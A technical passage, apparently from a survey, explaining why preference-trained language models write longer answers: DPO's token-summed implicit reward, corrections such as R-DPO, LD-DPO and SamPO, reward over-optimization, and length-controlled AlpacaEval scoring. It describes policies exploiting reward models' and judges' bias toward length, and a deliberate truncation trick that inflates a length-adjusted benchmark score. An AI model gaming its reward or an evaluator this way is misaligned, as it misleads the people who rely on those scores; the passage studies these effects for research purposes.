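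Reasoning models complicate the question because they write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* report (2025), output length grew rapidly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning. The reward model never scored the reasoning, so a preference for long answers can't directly explain its growth. NVIDIA added a bonus for shorter outputs, and verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

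In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of how much added length matters. They trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters with about 3 billion active at a time, using the same Skywork reward model that was used when GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3's answers. Training on quality scores alone lengthened the output by only about 10%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens on Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 on GLM-4.7-Flash. These counts include the reasoning, so we can't tell from them how much the visible answers grew.

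Weng and colleagues then tried to shorten the output without losing quality. They argue that an ordinary length penalty can make training reinforce the worse of two answers. Suppose a policy answers a question twice, once in 250 tokens with a score of 0.60 and once in 100 tokens with a score of 0.50. Training should reinforce the long answer, which scores above the average of 0.55. A penalty of 0.1 per 100 tokens lowers the scores to 0.35 and 0.40, so training reinforces the short answer instead.

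When applied to stored answers, the length adjustment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of them when the quality scores were finely graded, and for 0.3% when the same scores were converted to pass or fail. Such reversals might help explain why the 2023 length penalty failed to converge, although that penalty took a different form.

Their own method decides from quality alone which answers to reinforce. It then gives a bonus to above-average answers that are shorter than the other above-average ones, with a larger bonus when their quality scores are close. The resulting policies wrote about 25% fewer tokens than the models they started from and achieved 102% of the quality gain on Qwen3-4B and 98% on GLM-4.7-Flash. The Qwen3-4B figures are averages over three training runs, while the GLM-4.7-Flash figures come from one. In these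 experiments, the improvement didn't depend on longer output, at least when counting reasoning and answer together.

Training on quality scores alone raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 28.3 to 60.2 on the chat benchmark and from 47.5 to 80.6 on the creative-writing benchmark, both judged by GPT-4.1. But its score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise, checkable instructions.

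## Why does DPO lengthen answers when it has no reward model?

DPO-trained policies often write longer answers, even though DPO has no separate reward model whose bias toward long answers they could exploit. This happens partly because the DPO loss uses the policy itself as a reward model.

### The reward inside the policy

DPO runs the exact solution of PPO's objective backwards. If a policy is the exact solution for some reward, we can calculate that reward from the policy:

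$$r(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and *Z*(*x*) is the factor that makes the probabilities of all answers to a question sum to one. It is the same for every answer to that question, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry rule subtracts one score from the other. That leaves $r_\theta$, the implicit reward, which is zero if the policy and the reference model are equally likely to write the answer, and positive if the policy is more likely to. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one:

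$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from the reference model to give the preferred answer the same lead.

A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

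where |*y*| is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. Suppose β is 1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, which makes each token about 2% more likely. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of 2, and a 300-token answer has 6. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a four-point lead means a 98% chance of winning, although no single token in the longer answer gained more than any token in the shorter one.

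*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a known problem with DPO, that the implicit reward tends to rise with length, which often leads to unnecessarily long answers. But because the implicit reward sums the changes in log-probability over all tokens, it can also fall with length. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.02, the 300-token answer scores −6 and the 100-token answer scores −2.

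### Answers twice as long as the training data

Park and colleagues ran DPO on the open model Pythia 2.8B, separately on the HH conversations and the TL;DR summaries. They set β to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled answers to 256 questions from each dataset's evaluation set. On average, the policies' answers were about twice as long as both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, and they got longer as β got smaller.

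A policy that perfectly imitated the preferred answers would write about 80 tokens per answer on HH. The data's slight preference for longer answers can therefore explain why the policy's answers get longer, but not why they get so much longer.

Much of the added text was poor in the examples the researchers print. One user with large furniture to move asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The reference model answered "No." The DPO policy began with "yes and no", suggested buying the driver's manual for about $60, and ended by praising the reduction in plastic packaging. In a TL;DR example, a 40-year-old woman complained that her husband of 17 years never wants a date night. The DPO policy's summary wrongly called him her boyfriend of two years, then repeated the whole story. The researchers chose these examples because the DPO answers lost their comparisons, so they show possible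 failures rather than typical answers.

The extra length also appeared early in training. In a run on HH with β = 0.1, Park and colleagues tested the policy repeatedly over two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Within the first 10% of the first epoch, its answers were almost twice as long as the reference model's, and its win rate against the dataset's preferred answers peaked. After that, the answers kept getting longer and the KL divergence kept rising, but the win rate didn't improve. The researchers suspect that DPO quickly picked up length, which the GPT-4 judge also favored, and never learned the harder features of a good answer. But if the judge's bias alone explained the win rate, it should have kept rising as the answers grew, unless the judge's preference for length levels off.

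### Length bias outside the training data

To find out where the preference for length came from, Park and colleagues calculated DPO's implicit reward on the answers in the preference data and on answers that the DPO policy wrote. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. The researchers conclude that, as in classical RLHF, a reward that looks sound on the training data becomes biased on the unfamiliar answers that the policy starts to produce.

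Part of this contrast is arithmetic, however. A policy tends to write tokens that it favors more than the reference model does, so the average log-ratio on its own answers is positive (this average is the KL divergence, which can't be negative). Longer answers sum the log-ratio over more tokens, so their totals tend to be larger.

The reverse holds for text that resembles the reference model's output. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO starts, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The implicit reward of those answers should then average below zero and fall as the policy moves away from the reference model.

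Reward can therefore correlate with length on the policy's own answers even when those answers haven't grown much. Park and colleagues' results fit this, because the 30–46% range includes policies trained with their length correction, which wrote answers about as long as the reference model's. The correlation shows that the implicit reward behaves differently on new text, but it is weaker evidence that this difference caused the lengthening.

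DPO also has no way to detect the problem during training. PPO samples answers from the policy and calculates the KL penalty on them, so a sudden change in the policy's behavior increases the penalty. DPO calculates its loss only on stored pairs. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the exact solution, not on the way there. If the policy starts writing 160-token answers where the data has 80-token ones, no term in the loss directly penalizes the change.

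### Taking length out of the loss

Park and colleagues' remedy, known as R-DPO (for regularized DPO), starts from PPO's objective and subtracts α for every token of the answer, so that the policy maximizes *r*(*x*,*y*) − α|*y*| minus the KL penalty. The exact solution changes accordingly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for *r* gives the implicit reward from before plus α|*y*|. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

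$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because *r* stands for whatever drove the raters' choices, and R-DPO assumes that length contributed α points per token to it. If the preferred answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the rater's choice, so the policy learns less from the pair.

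The length term changes how much each pair influences the policy during training. A pair's influence is proportional to its gradient weight, σ(−*m*), where the margin *m* is everything inside the σ in the loss. Suppose α is 0.01 and the policy still matches the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. Without the length term, the weight is σ(0) = 0.50. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term adds 2 to the margin, and the weight falls to σ(−2) = 0.12. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens shorter, the weight rises to σ(2) = 0.88, about seven times the weight of the pair in which the longer answer won.

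For a pair with the average HH gap of four tokens, the weight only falls from 0.50 to 0.49. But answer lengths in HH vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so the correction mainly affects pairs with large gaps. The correction depends only on token count, so R-DPO would discount the longer tyre answer, with its advice about the thorn, as much as the padded answer about leap years.

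Developers also cannot determine the right α from their data. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, study a more general version of DPO that gives each annotator a bias parameter for an attribute such as length. They prove that the annotators' choices reveal each annotator's bias relative to the others, but not their average bias. The data would be the same whether longer answers really are better or every annotator overrates them equally. These two cases call for different policies, so someone has to decide how much of the preference for length is legitimate.

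### What R-DPO achieved

On both datasets, R-DPO's answers were much shorter than standard DPO's but still slightly longer than the reference model's. The rental-truck answer shrank to two sentences that answered no and gave the requirements, including 2.5 years of driving experience, a figure the policy may well have hallucinated.

When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers, R-DPO's win rate was slightly higher than standard DPO's on HH and slightly lower on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant. Park and colleagues find this encouraging because GPT-4 favors long answers, so a similar win rate with shorter answers suggests better content.

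R-DPO's gains over standard DPO are larger when the policies compared write answers of similar length. R-DPO policies trained at a low β wrote answers about as long as those of standard DPO policies trained at β = 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and close to 15% higher on TL;DR.

However, the policies in that comparison differ in more than the length term. The standard policies at β = 0.5 stayed close to the reference model, while the R-DPO policies had a significantly higher KL divergence from it. The result suggests that a policy must be able to move away from the reference model to improve, and that R-DPO allows this without the extra length.

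In the two-epoch run on HH, R-DPO's win rate rose throughout instead of peaking early, and its answers barely grew at first. Its final win rate was higher than standard DPO's, while its answers were almost half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% of DPO's.

The researchers ran a smaller test on Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, with UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had labeled. Standard DPO lengthened answers only from 252 to 276 tokens, and R-DPO brought them down to 269. Their MT-Bench scores were nearly equal, 6.48 for DPO and 6.50 for R-DPO. So the doubling doesn't carry over to a second model and dataset, even within this paper.

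Park and colleagues list several limits of their work. Their method needs an explicit formula for the feature it penalizes, so it may not prevent policies from exploiting features other than length. They studied only DPO, and their main experiments used one model size and two fairly small public datasets. They didn't know how the problem would change with larger models or better data.

### Does the sum over tokens cause the lengthening?

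A second explanation puts the fault in the formula itself. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how sensitive the DPO loss is to the probability of each answer. The ratio of the two sensitivities turns out to be

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

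Long answers have very low probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 110-token answer is 1,024 times less likely than a 100-token answer. When the preferred answer is longer, the loss is far more sensitive to its probability than to the rejected answer's, so Liu and colleagues infer that DPO mostly makes the preferred answer more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO mostly makes it less likely, which doesn't necessarily make the short preferred answer more likely. The policy would then learn mostly from comparisons that the longer answer wins.

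The derivation is correct, but the ratio doesn't show that DPO concentrates on long preferred answers. Training adjusts a model's weights, which change probabilities in proportion to their size, and the loss is equally sensitive to a 1% change in either answer's probability. The 1,024-fold difference in the probabilities exactly offsets the 1,024-fold difference in the loss's sensitivity to absolute changes.

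Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that a much longer preferred answer gets an overestimated reward because the reward sums over more tokens, and that such pairs then contribute more to the gradient. But their gradient formula gives these pairs less weight. The weight is βσ(−Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward, so an inflated lead makes the weight smaller. According to the paper, a reader corrected the formula in an earlier draft, which may be why the text and formula disagree. A long answer does contribute gradient from more tokens, so the net effect on length isn't obvious from the algebra.

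Their experiment is more persuasive. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the preferred answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter, and used each to train the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7 across five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. DPO on the long-preferred pairs raised the average to 51.0, while DPO on the short-preferred pairs lowered it to 40.6 and reduced the instruction-following score from 37 to 6.

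They then repeated the training with SamPO, a variant of DPO that randomly drops tokens from the longer answer until both answers contribute the same number of terms to the sum. After training on the short-preferred pairs, the average benchmark score was 49.7, the same as before training. Because these were the same pairs as in the failed run, the collapse must have come from the way DPO adds up the tokens and not from the labels alone. The researchers report benchmark scores for these runs but no answer lengths, so the experiment shows that DPO handles length differences badly, but not that this makes answers longer.

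Liu and colleagues' remedy, LD-DPO, still sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, but it multiplies those past the length of the shorter answer in the pair by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.02 per token, a factor of 0.5 would reduce the 300-token answer's total from 6 to 4 when the other answer had 100 tokens.

They tested it on three model families of 7 to 13 billion parameters, once starting from a basic model fine-tuned on example conversations and once from the developer's own chat model. All preference training used UltraFeedback. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

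| Starting model | Before training | DPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, basic | 220 | 266 | 198 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, basic | 167 | 235 | 155 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 318 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, basic | 173 | 204 | 168 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 365 | 356 |

DPO lengthened the answers in all six cases, by 8% to 41%, much less than the doubling on Pythia. LD-DPO reversed the increase and raised the length-controlled win rate over DPO's by 1.9 to 5.3 points. The researchers picked LD-DPO's discount factor separately for each model, apparently on the same benchmarks, while R-DPO used α = 0.05 throughout, so the comparison between the two corrections is biased toward LD-DPO.

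The best discount factor was never zero, so ignoring the extra tokens altogether made the policies worse. For the chat models, it was 0.3 on Llama 2, 0.5 on Llama 3 and 0.6 on Qwen2. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra text carries some preference information and that more capable models extract it better. The evidence for the second claim is only suggestive, since it comes from three model families.

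One of their results fits poorly with their explanation. If DPO lengthens answers mainly by promoting long preferred ones, discounting only the preferred answers should remove most of the growth, and discounting only the rejected answers should do little. On the Llama 3 chat model, the two versions shortened answers almost equally, from an average of 393 tokens to 352 and 351. Discounting both reduced the average to 308.

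Summing over tokens doesn't always produce long answers, either. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that also trains on a third, "gold" answer for each question. Its loss adds up token probabilities without dividing by length, yet the resulting policies weren't verbose. SimPO, a variant that divides by length, is based on the view that the sum itself causes long answers, and the paper presents its result as a challenge to that view.

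### Over-optimization beyond length

Rafailov and colleagues treat longer answers as one symptom of a wider problem. (Park and Rafailov worked on both this study and the R-DPO paper, so the two aren't independent.) They compared DPO with two close relatives, IPO and SLiC. If *z* is the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward, the three losses are:

- DPO: −log σ(*z*)
- IPO: (*z* − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − *z*)

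They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with each loss and seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the human-written summaries. For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Earlier researchers had found the same hump in classical RLHF, where a policy's true quality falls while its reward-model score keeps rising. They described it with the formula

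$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

in which *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula also fits the win rates of all three direct methods. The policies with the most freedom to move did best after only a quarter of an epoch and got worse from then on. IPO suffered least, perhaps because its loss starts to rise again once the lead passes one point, while DPO's keeps falling however large the lead becomes.

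When Rafailov and colleagues tried R-DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell, which suggests that length is not the main cause of the decline. R-DPO did better than standard DPO after an adjustment for length, but worse among policies that stayed close to the reference model, and the researchers say it might even make over-optimization worse. Park and colleagues, by contrast, saw steady improvement on HH, but the two studies used different datasets, and the HH result came from a single value of β.

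One explanation is that very different policies can fit the same preference pairs equally well. Suppose a question has only three possible answers, and one rater preferred answer 1 to answer 2 while another preferred 2 to 1. The DPO loss depends only on how answers 1 and 2 compare, and it is lowest when they come out equal. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes answer 3, which no rater saw.

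One experiment tested whether training really drifts this way by giving a small neural network a toy task with three possible actions at each step. The dataset contained a single preference between two sequences of actions. Under all three losses, the network gave substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

This argument does not imply that the drift must be towards longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that it goes in that direction because models with limited capacity rely on simple features, and length is among the simplest. When they regressed the implicit reward on the length of the policies' own answers, length explained much more of the reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when β kept the policy close to the reference model. But Park and colleagues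 found the shortest answers under those conditions, so this regression is a poor predictor of how long a policy's answers will be.

These explanations are partly compatible. The labels slightly favor longer answers, summing over tokens turns a small per-token change into a large change in reward, and a loss computed only on stored pairs does little to stop the policy from going beyond the data. None of the experiments separates the three effects well enough to show how much each contributes.

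### How well the result carries over to other models

When Lu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with DPO, its answers grew by about 42%, from 262 to 372 tokens. With R-DPO, they were 250 tokens long. DPO on the same data lengthened the Llama 3 8B chat model's answers by only one token, to 422. Lu and colleagues attribute the small change to the extensive preference training Meta had already given that model.

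But Liu and colleagues started from the same Llama 3 chat model, used the same preference data and benchmark, and found a 21% increase in length. Their starting model averaged 326 tokens per answer, while Lu and colleagues' averaged 421, so the two groups must have generated or counted answers differently.

DPO can even shorten answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that on Arena-Hard, DPO reduced the average answer from 1,254 to 921 tokens for a model fine-tuned on example answers and from 580 to 533 for an instruction-tuned model. Their win rates rose from 10% to 39% and from 38% to 54%, respectively. R-DPO's answers were shorter still, at 731 and 524 tokens. The first model's answers may have become shorter because they were so long to begin with.

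The source of the labels also affects length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a policy trained on pairs labeled by GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs in which the larger model's answer automatically counted as preferred. But labeling by model size can still favor longer answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that when answers from Qwen3-4B count as preferred over answers from Qwen3-0.6B, the preferred answer is longer in 82% of pairs, with a median gap of 510 characters. In a comparable dataset from the Olmo 2 models, it is longer in only 55% of pairs. The 82% figure reflects a far stronger length bias than any in the 2023 datasets, and DPO can easily learn to favor length instead of quality from such data.

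Results for R-DPO are also mixed. Lu and colleagues repeated the HH experiment on Pythia 2.8B and found that R-DPO barely shortened answers, to 246 tokens from DPO's 250. Their table gives the same length, to two decimals, for another method, so one of the figures may be a copying error. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), where the policy goes through several rounds of DPO, R-DPO with α = 0.01 cut the average length by only about 6%.

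The most recent evidence with human raters comes from Ferrara and colleagues, who trained a 0.5-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators. DPO lengthened both models' answers. Their own method, which learns the annotators' bias towards longer answers as a separate parameter, removed about half of the increase with no loss in judged quality.

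Evidence on much larger models is thin. Lu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen1.5 with 72 billion parameters on about 480,000 pairs and had 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or not. The share of acceptable answers was 70% before preference training, 72% after DPO and 78% after SamPO. In role-play conversations, DPO lowered the share from 59% to 57%. They don't report how long this model's answers were, so we can't tell whether DPO lengthened them.

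## How does length-controlled evaluation work, and what does it miss?

Researchers often test preference-trained models on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from 2023. The tested model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each pair of answers. The first version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. Since January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo has been both the baseline and the judge, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better instead of only picking the better answer.

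AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the two answers but did not adjust for length, because human raters seemed to favor longer answers too. According to its documentation, when one answer was more than 30 characters longer, GPT-4 preferred it 68% of the time and crowd workers did so 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of human raters in 62.2% of cases, while a single human rater matched the majority of the others in 65.7%.

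This became a problem once developers began to compete on the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the rankings of 19 March 2024. Three of the top 15 entries wrote longer answers than the baseline, which averaged 2,049 characters. All three were open models with the reward model PairRM in their names. The highest-ranked was a Mistral model, trained with DPO by the company Snorkel, that sampled 16 answers to each instruction and kept the best-scoring one. It averaged 2,616 characters and won 34.9% of comparisons. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, averaged 1,388 characters and won 29.0%.

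### Setting the length difference to zero

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$q(y=1 \mid z_m, z_b, m, b, x) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

*m* is the tested model, *b* the baseline, *x* the instruction, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ the two answers. The outcome *y* is 1 if the judge prefers the tested model's answer, and the logistic function is the same σ as in the Bradley-Terry rule. The θ terms are the models' general abilities. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of instruction *x*.

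The middle term measures the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and passes the result through tanh, a function that levels off at 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's adds 0.76 times φ, and one two standard deviations longer adds only 0.96 times φ.

The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. The estimate of φ comes from differences between instructions. If a model wins more often on the instructions where its answers are unusually long compared with the baseline's, φ is positive.

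The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages the predictions over all the instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

Removing the length term lowered the Snorkel model's win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. As an illustration that ignores differences between instructions, suppose the ability terms add up to −0.85, φ is 0.5 and every answer is half a standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.5 × tanh(0.5), or 0.23, and the total is −0.62, which the logistic function turns into a 35% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.85 and the chance is 30%.

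Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, saw its win rate rise from 29.0% to 40.4%. It went from six points behind the Snorkel model to ten points ahead. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. The rankings can't show whether the developers wanted long answers or got them as a by-product of preference training.

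### Does the adjustment make the scores better?

The main check on the length adjustment is agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, though the starting value in the paper is 0.94. The correlation covers 38 models, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so it is plausible but not firmly established.

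LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, found a lower correlation on 20 leading models. In its *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), length-controlled AlpacaEval had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the human votes, against 0.94 for LMSYS's own benchmark, Arena-Hard. Strong models are closer together and harder to rank, which may explain part of the drop from 0.98. LMSYS also measured how reliably each benchmark agreed with the Arena on pairs of models that the votes clearly separated. AlpacaEval scored 81.2% and Arena-Hard 89.1%, out of a possible 100%.

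Dubois and colleagues also tested whether a model could raise its score just by writing more. They told the same models to answer either as concisely as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or in as much detail as possible. The table shows how much each model's win rate, in percent, changed between the concise and detailed answers.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Gap in points | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed | Gap in points |
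|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 to 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 | 2.3 |

Across these models, the variation between concise, default and detailed answers fell from 25% of the average score to 10%. The adjustment worked very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. But the gap between concise and detailed answers only narrowed from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the June 2023 GPT-4, and it widened slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The relative variation fell for these two models mostly because their scores rose. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail than its default still raised its length-controlled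 win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, either because its detailed answers were better or because the regression corrected too little.

An adjustment that gives credit for short answers also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of the resulting set was 3.7%. Because the model lost when its answers were short and won when they weren't, the regression predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The researchers then added a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's ability before it attributes them to length. This reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw rate.

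They also compared two simpler adjustments. Averaging the separate win rates for longer and shorter answers left the score far more open to this trick, which raised it by 40.8 points. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference limited the gain to 3.6 points, but the correlation with the Arena was slightly lower, at 0.96.

Adjusting for length can change which training methods seem to work. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that most of the preference-training methods it tested on a small model raised the raw win rate, but many lowered the length-controlled win rate. The method that did best on both measures won about 36% of comparisons before the adjustment and about 17% after it.

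### When longer answers say more

The regression doesn't separate useful length from padding, and neither does the length adjustment that Stiennon and colleagues made for summaries. If a model writes more only when it has something to add, such as the thorn in the tyre example, φ is positive and correcting for length removes part of a deserved advantage. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

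An experiment by LMSYS suggests that judges reward detail and not just length. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to be "chatty" lengthened its answers from 328 to 361 tokens but hardly changed its win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge (23.2% to 23.9%). Telling it to explain things thoroughly lengthened its answers to 421 tokens and raised its win rate to 29.9%. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the thorough answers raised the win rate from 28.0% to 40.8%. However, the chatty answers were only about 10% longer than the default ones, so the experiment is a weak test of padding.

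Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested the adjustment against human raters in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, which divides the win rate into information mass and a part that doesn't depend on length. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions with three prompts, one asking for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

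They also built AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that compares each tested answer with a baseline answer of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five baseline answers to each instruction, one in each length band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge uses the one in the same band as the tested answer. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Prompt | Human raters, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | Human raters, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
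|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model's answers would win if both sides' answers were equally long, so human verdicts on length-matched answers are a fairer standard for it than verdicts on answers of different lengths. It differs from the length-matched verdicts by 5.6 points for the concise answers, 1.9 for the detailed ones and 9.5 for the detailed, relevant and logical ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that it matches human preferences poorly, but they base this on verdicts on answers of different lengths, from which it differs by up to 24 points.

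The last of these errors is the kind we would expect from the tyre example. Human raters preferred those answers to a baseline of similar length 59% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate put them slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's default answers. The regression seems to have attributed some of their quality to length. Part of the gap could also come from the matched baseline because, as Hu and colleagues mention, GPT-4 Turbo may write worse answers when it has to meet a word count.

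Hu and colleagues also used their benchmark to measure how much of DPO's gain comes from length. They compared the Tulu 2 models before and after DPO, including one with 70 billion parameters, which is much larger than most models studied in this literature.

| Tulu 2 model | Increase in answer length | Gain in raw win rate | Gain with matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39% | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
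| 13B | 44% | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 45% | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

DPO lengthened the largest model's answers as much as the smaller models', so the effect persists up to at least 70 billion parameters. Matching answer lengths removed about a third of DPO's gain for the 7B model and about a sixth for the 70B model. Most of the gain remained, although the judge may also have favored other features that DPO introduced.

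We often can't tell whether the length adjustment has removed a bias or a real improvement. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels got a low AlpacaEval score, which the paper attributes to the length correction because that policy wrote longer answers. But without a separate measure of quality, the low score could also mean that the answers were poor.

### One feature of one judge

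The regression corrects only for length. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, GPT-4 chose the answer with a list over the one without it 69% of the time, and the regression doesn't correct for this preference unless lists also make the answers longer. Dubois and colleagues point out that developers could add other features to the regression, and Chatbot Arena later did so for formatting.

The 0.98 correlation also applies only to the original judge and baseline. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) makes this point about its own tests, which use a different set-up, and warns against comparing its scores with the public leaderboard or with other papers. Researchers sometimes overlook such differences because the scores are all called length-controlled win rates. Some software doesn't adjust for length at all. For example, the documentation for EvalScope's *alpaca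 eval* states that it reports only the raw win rate.

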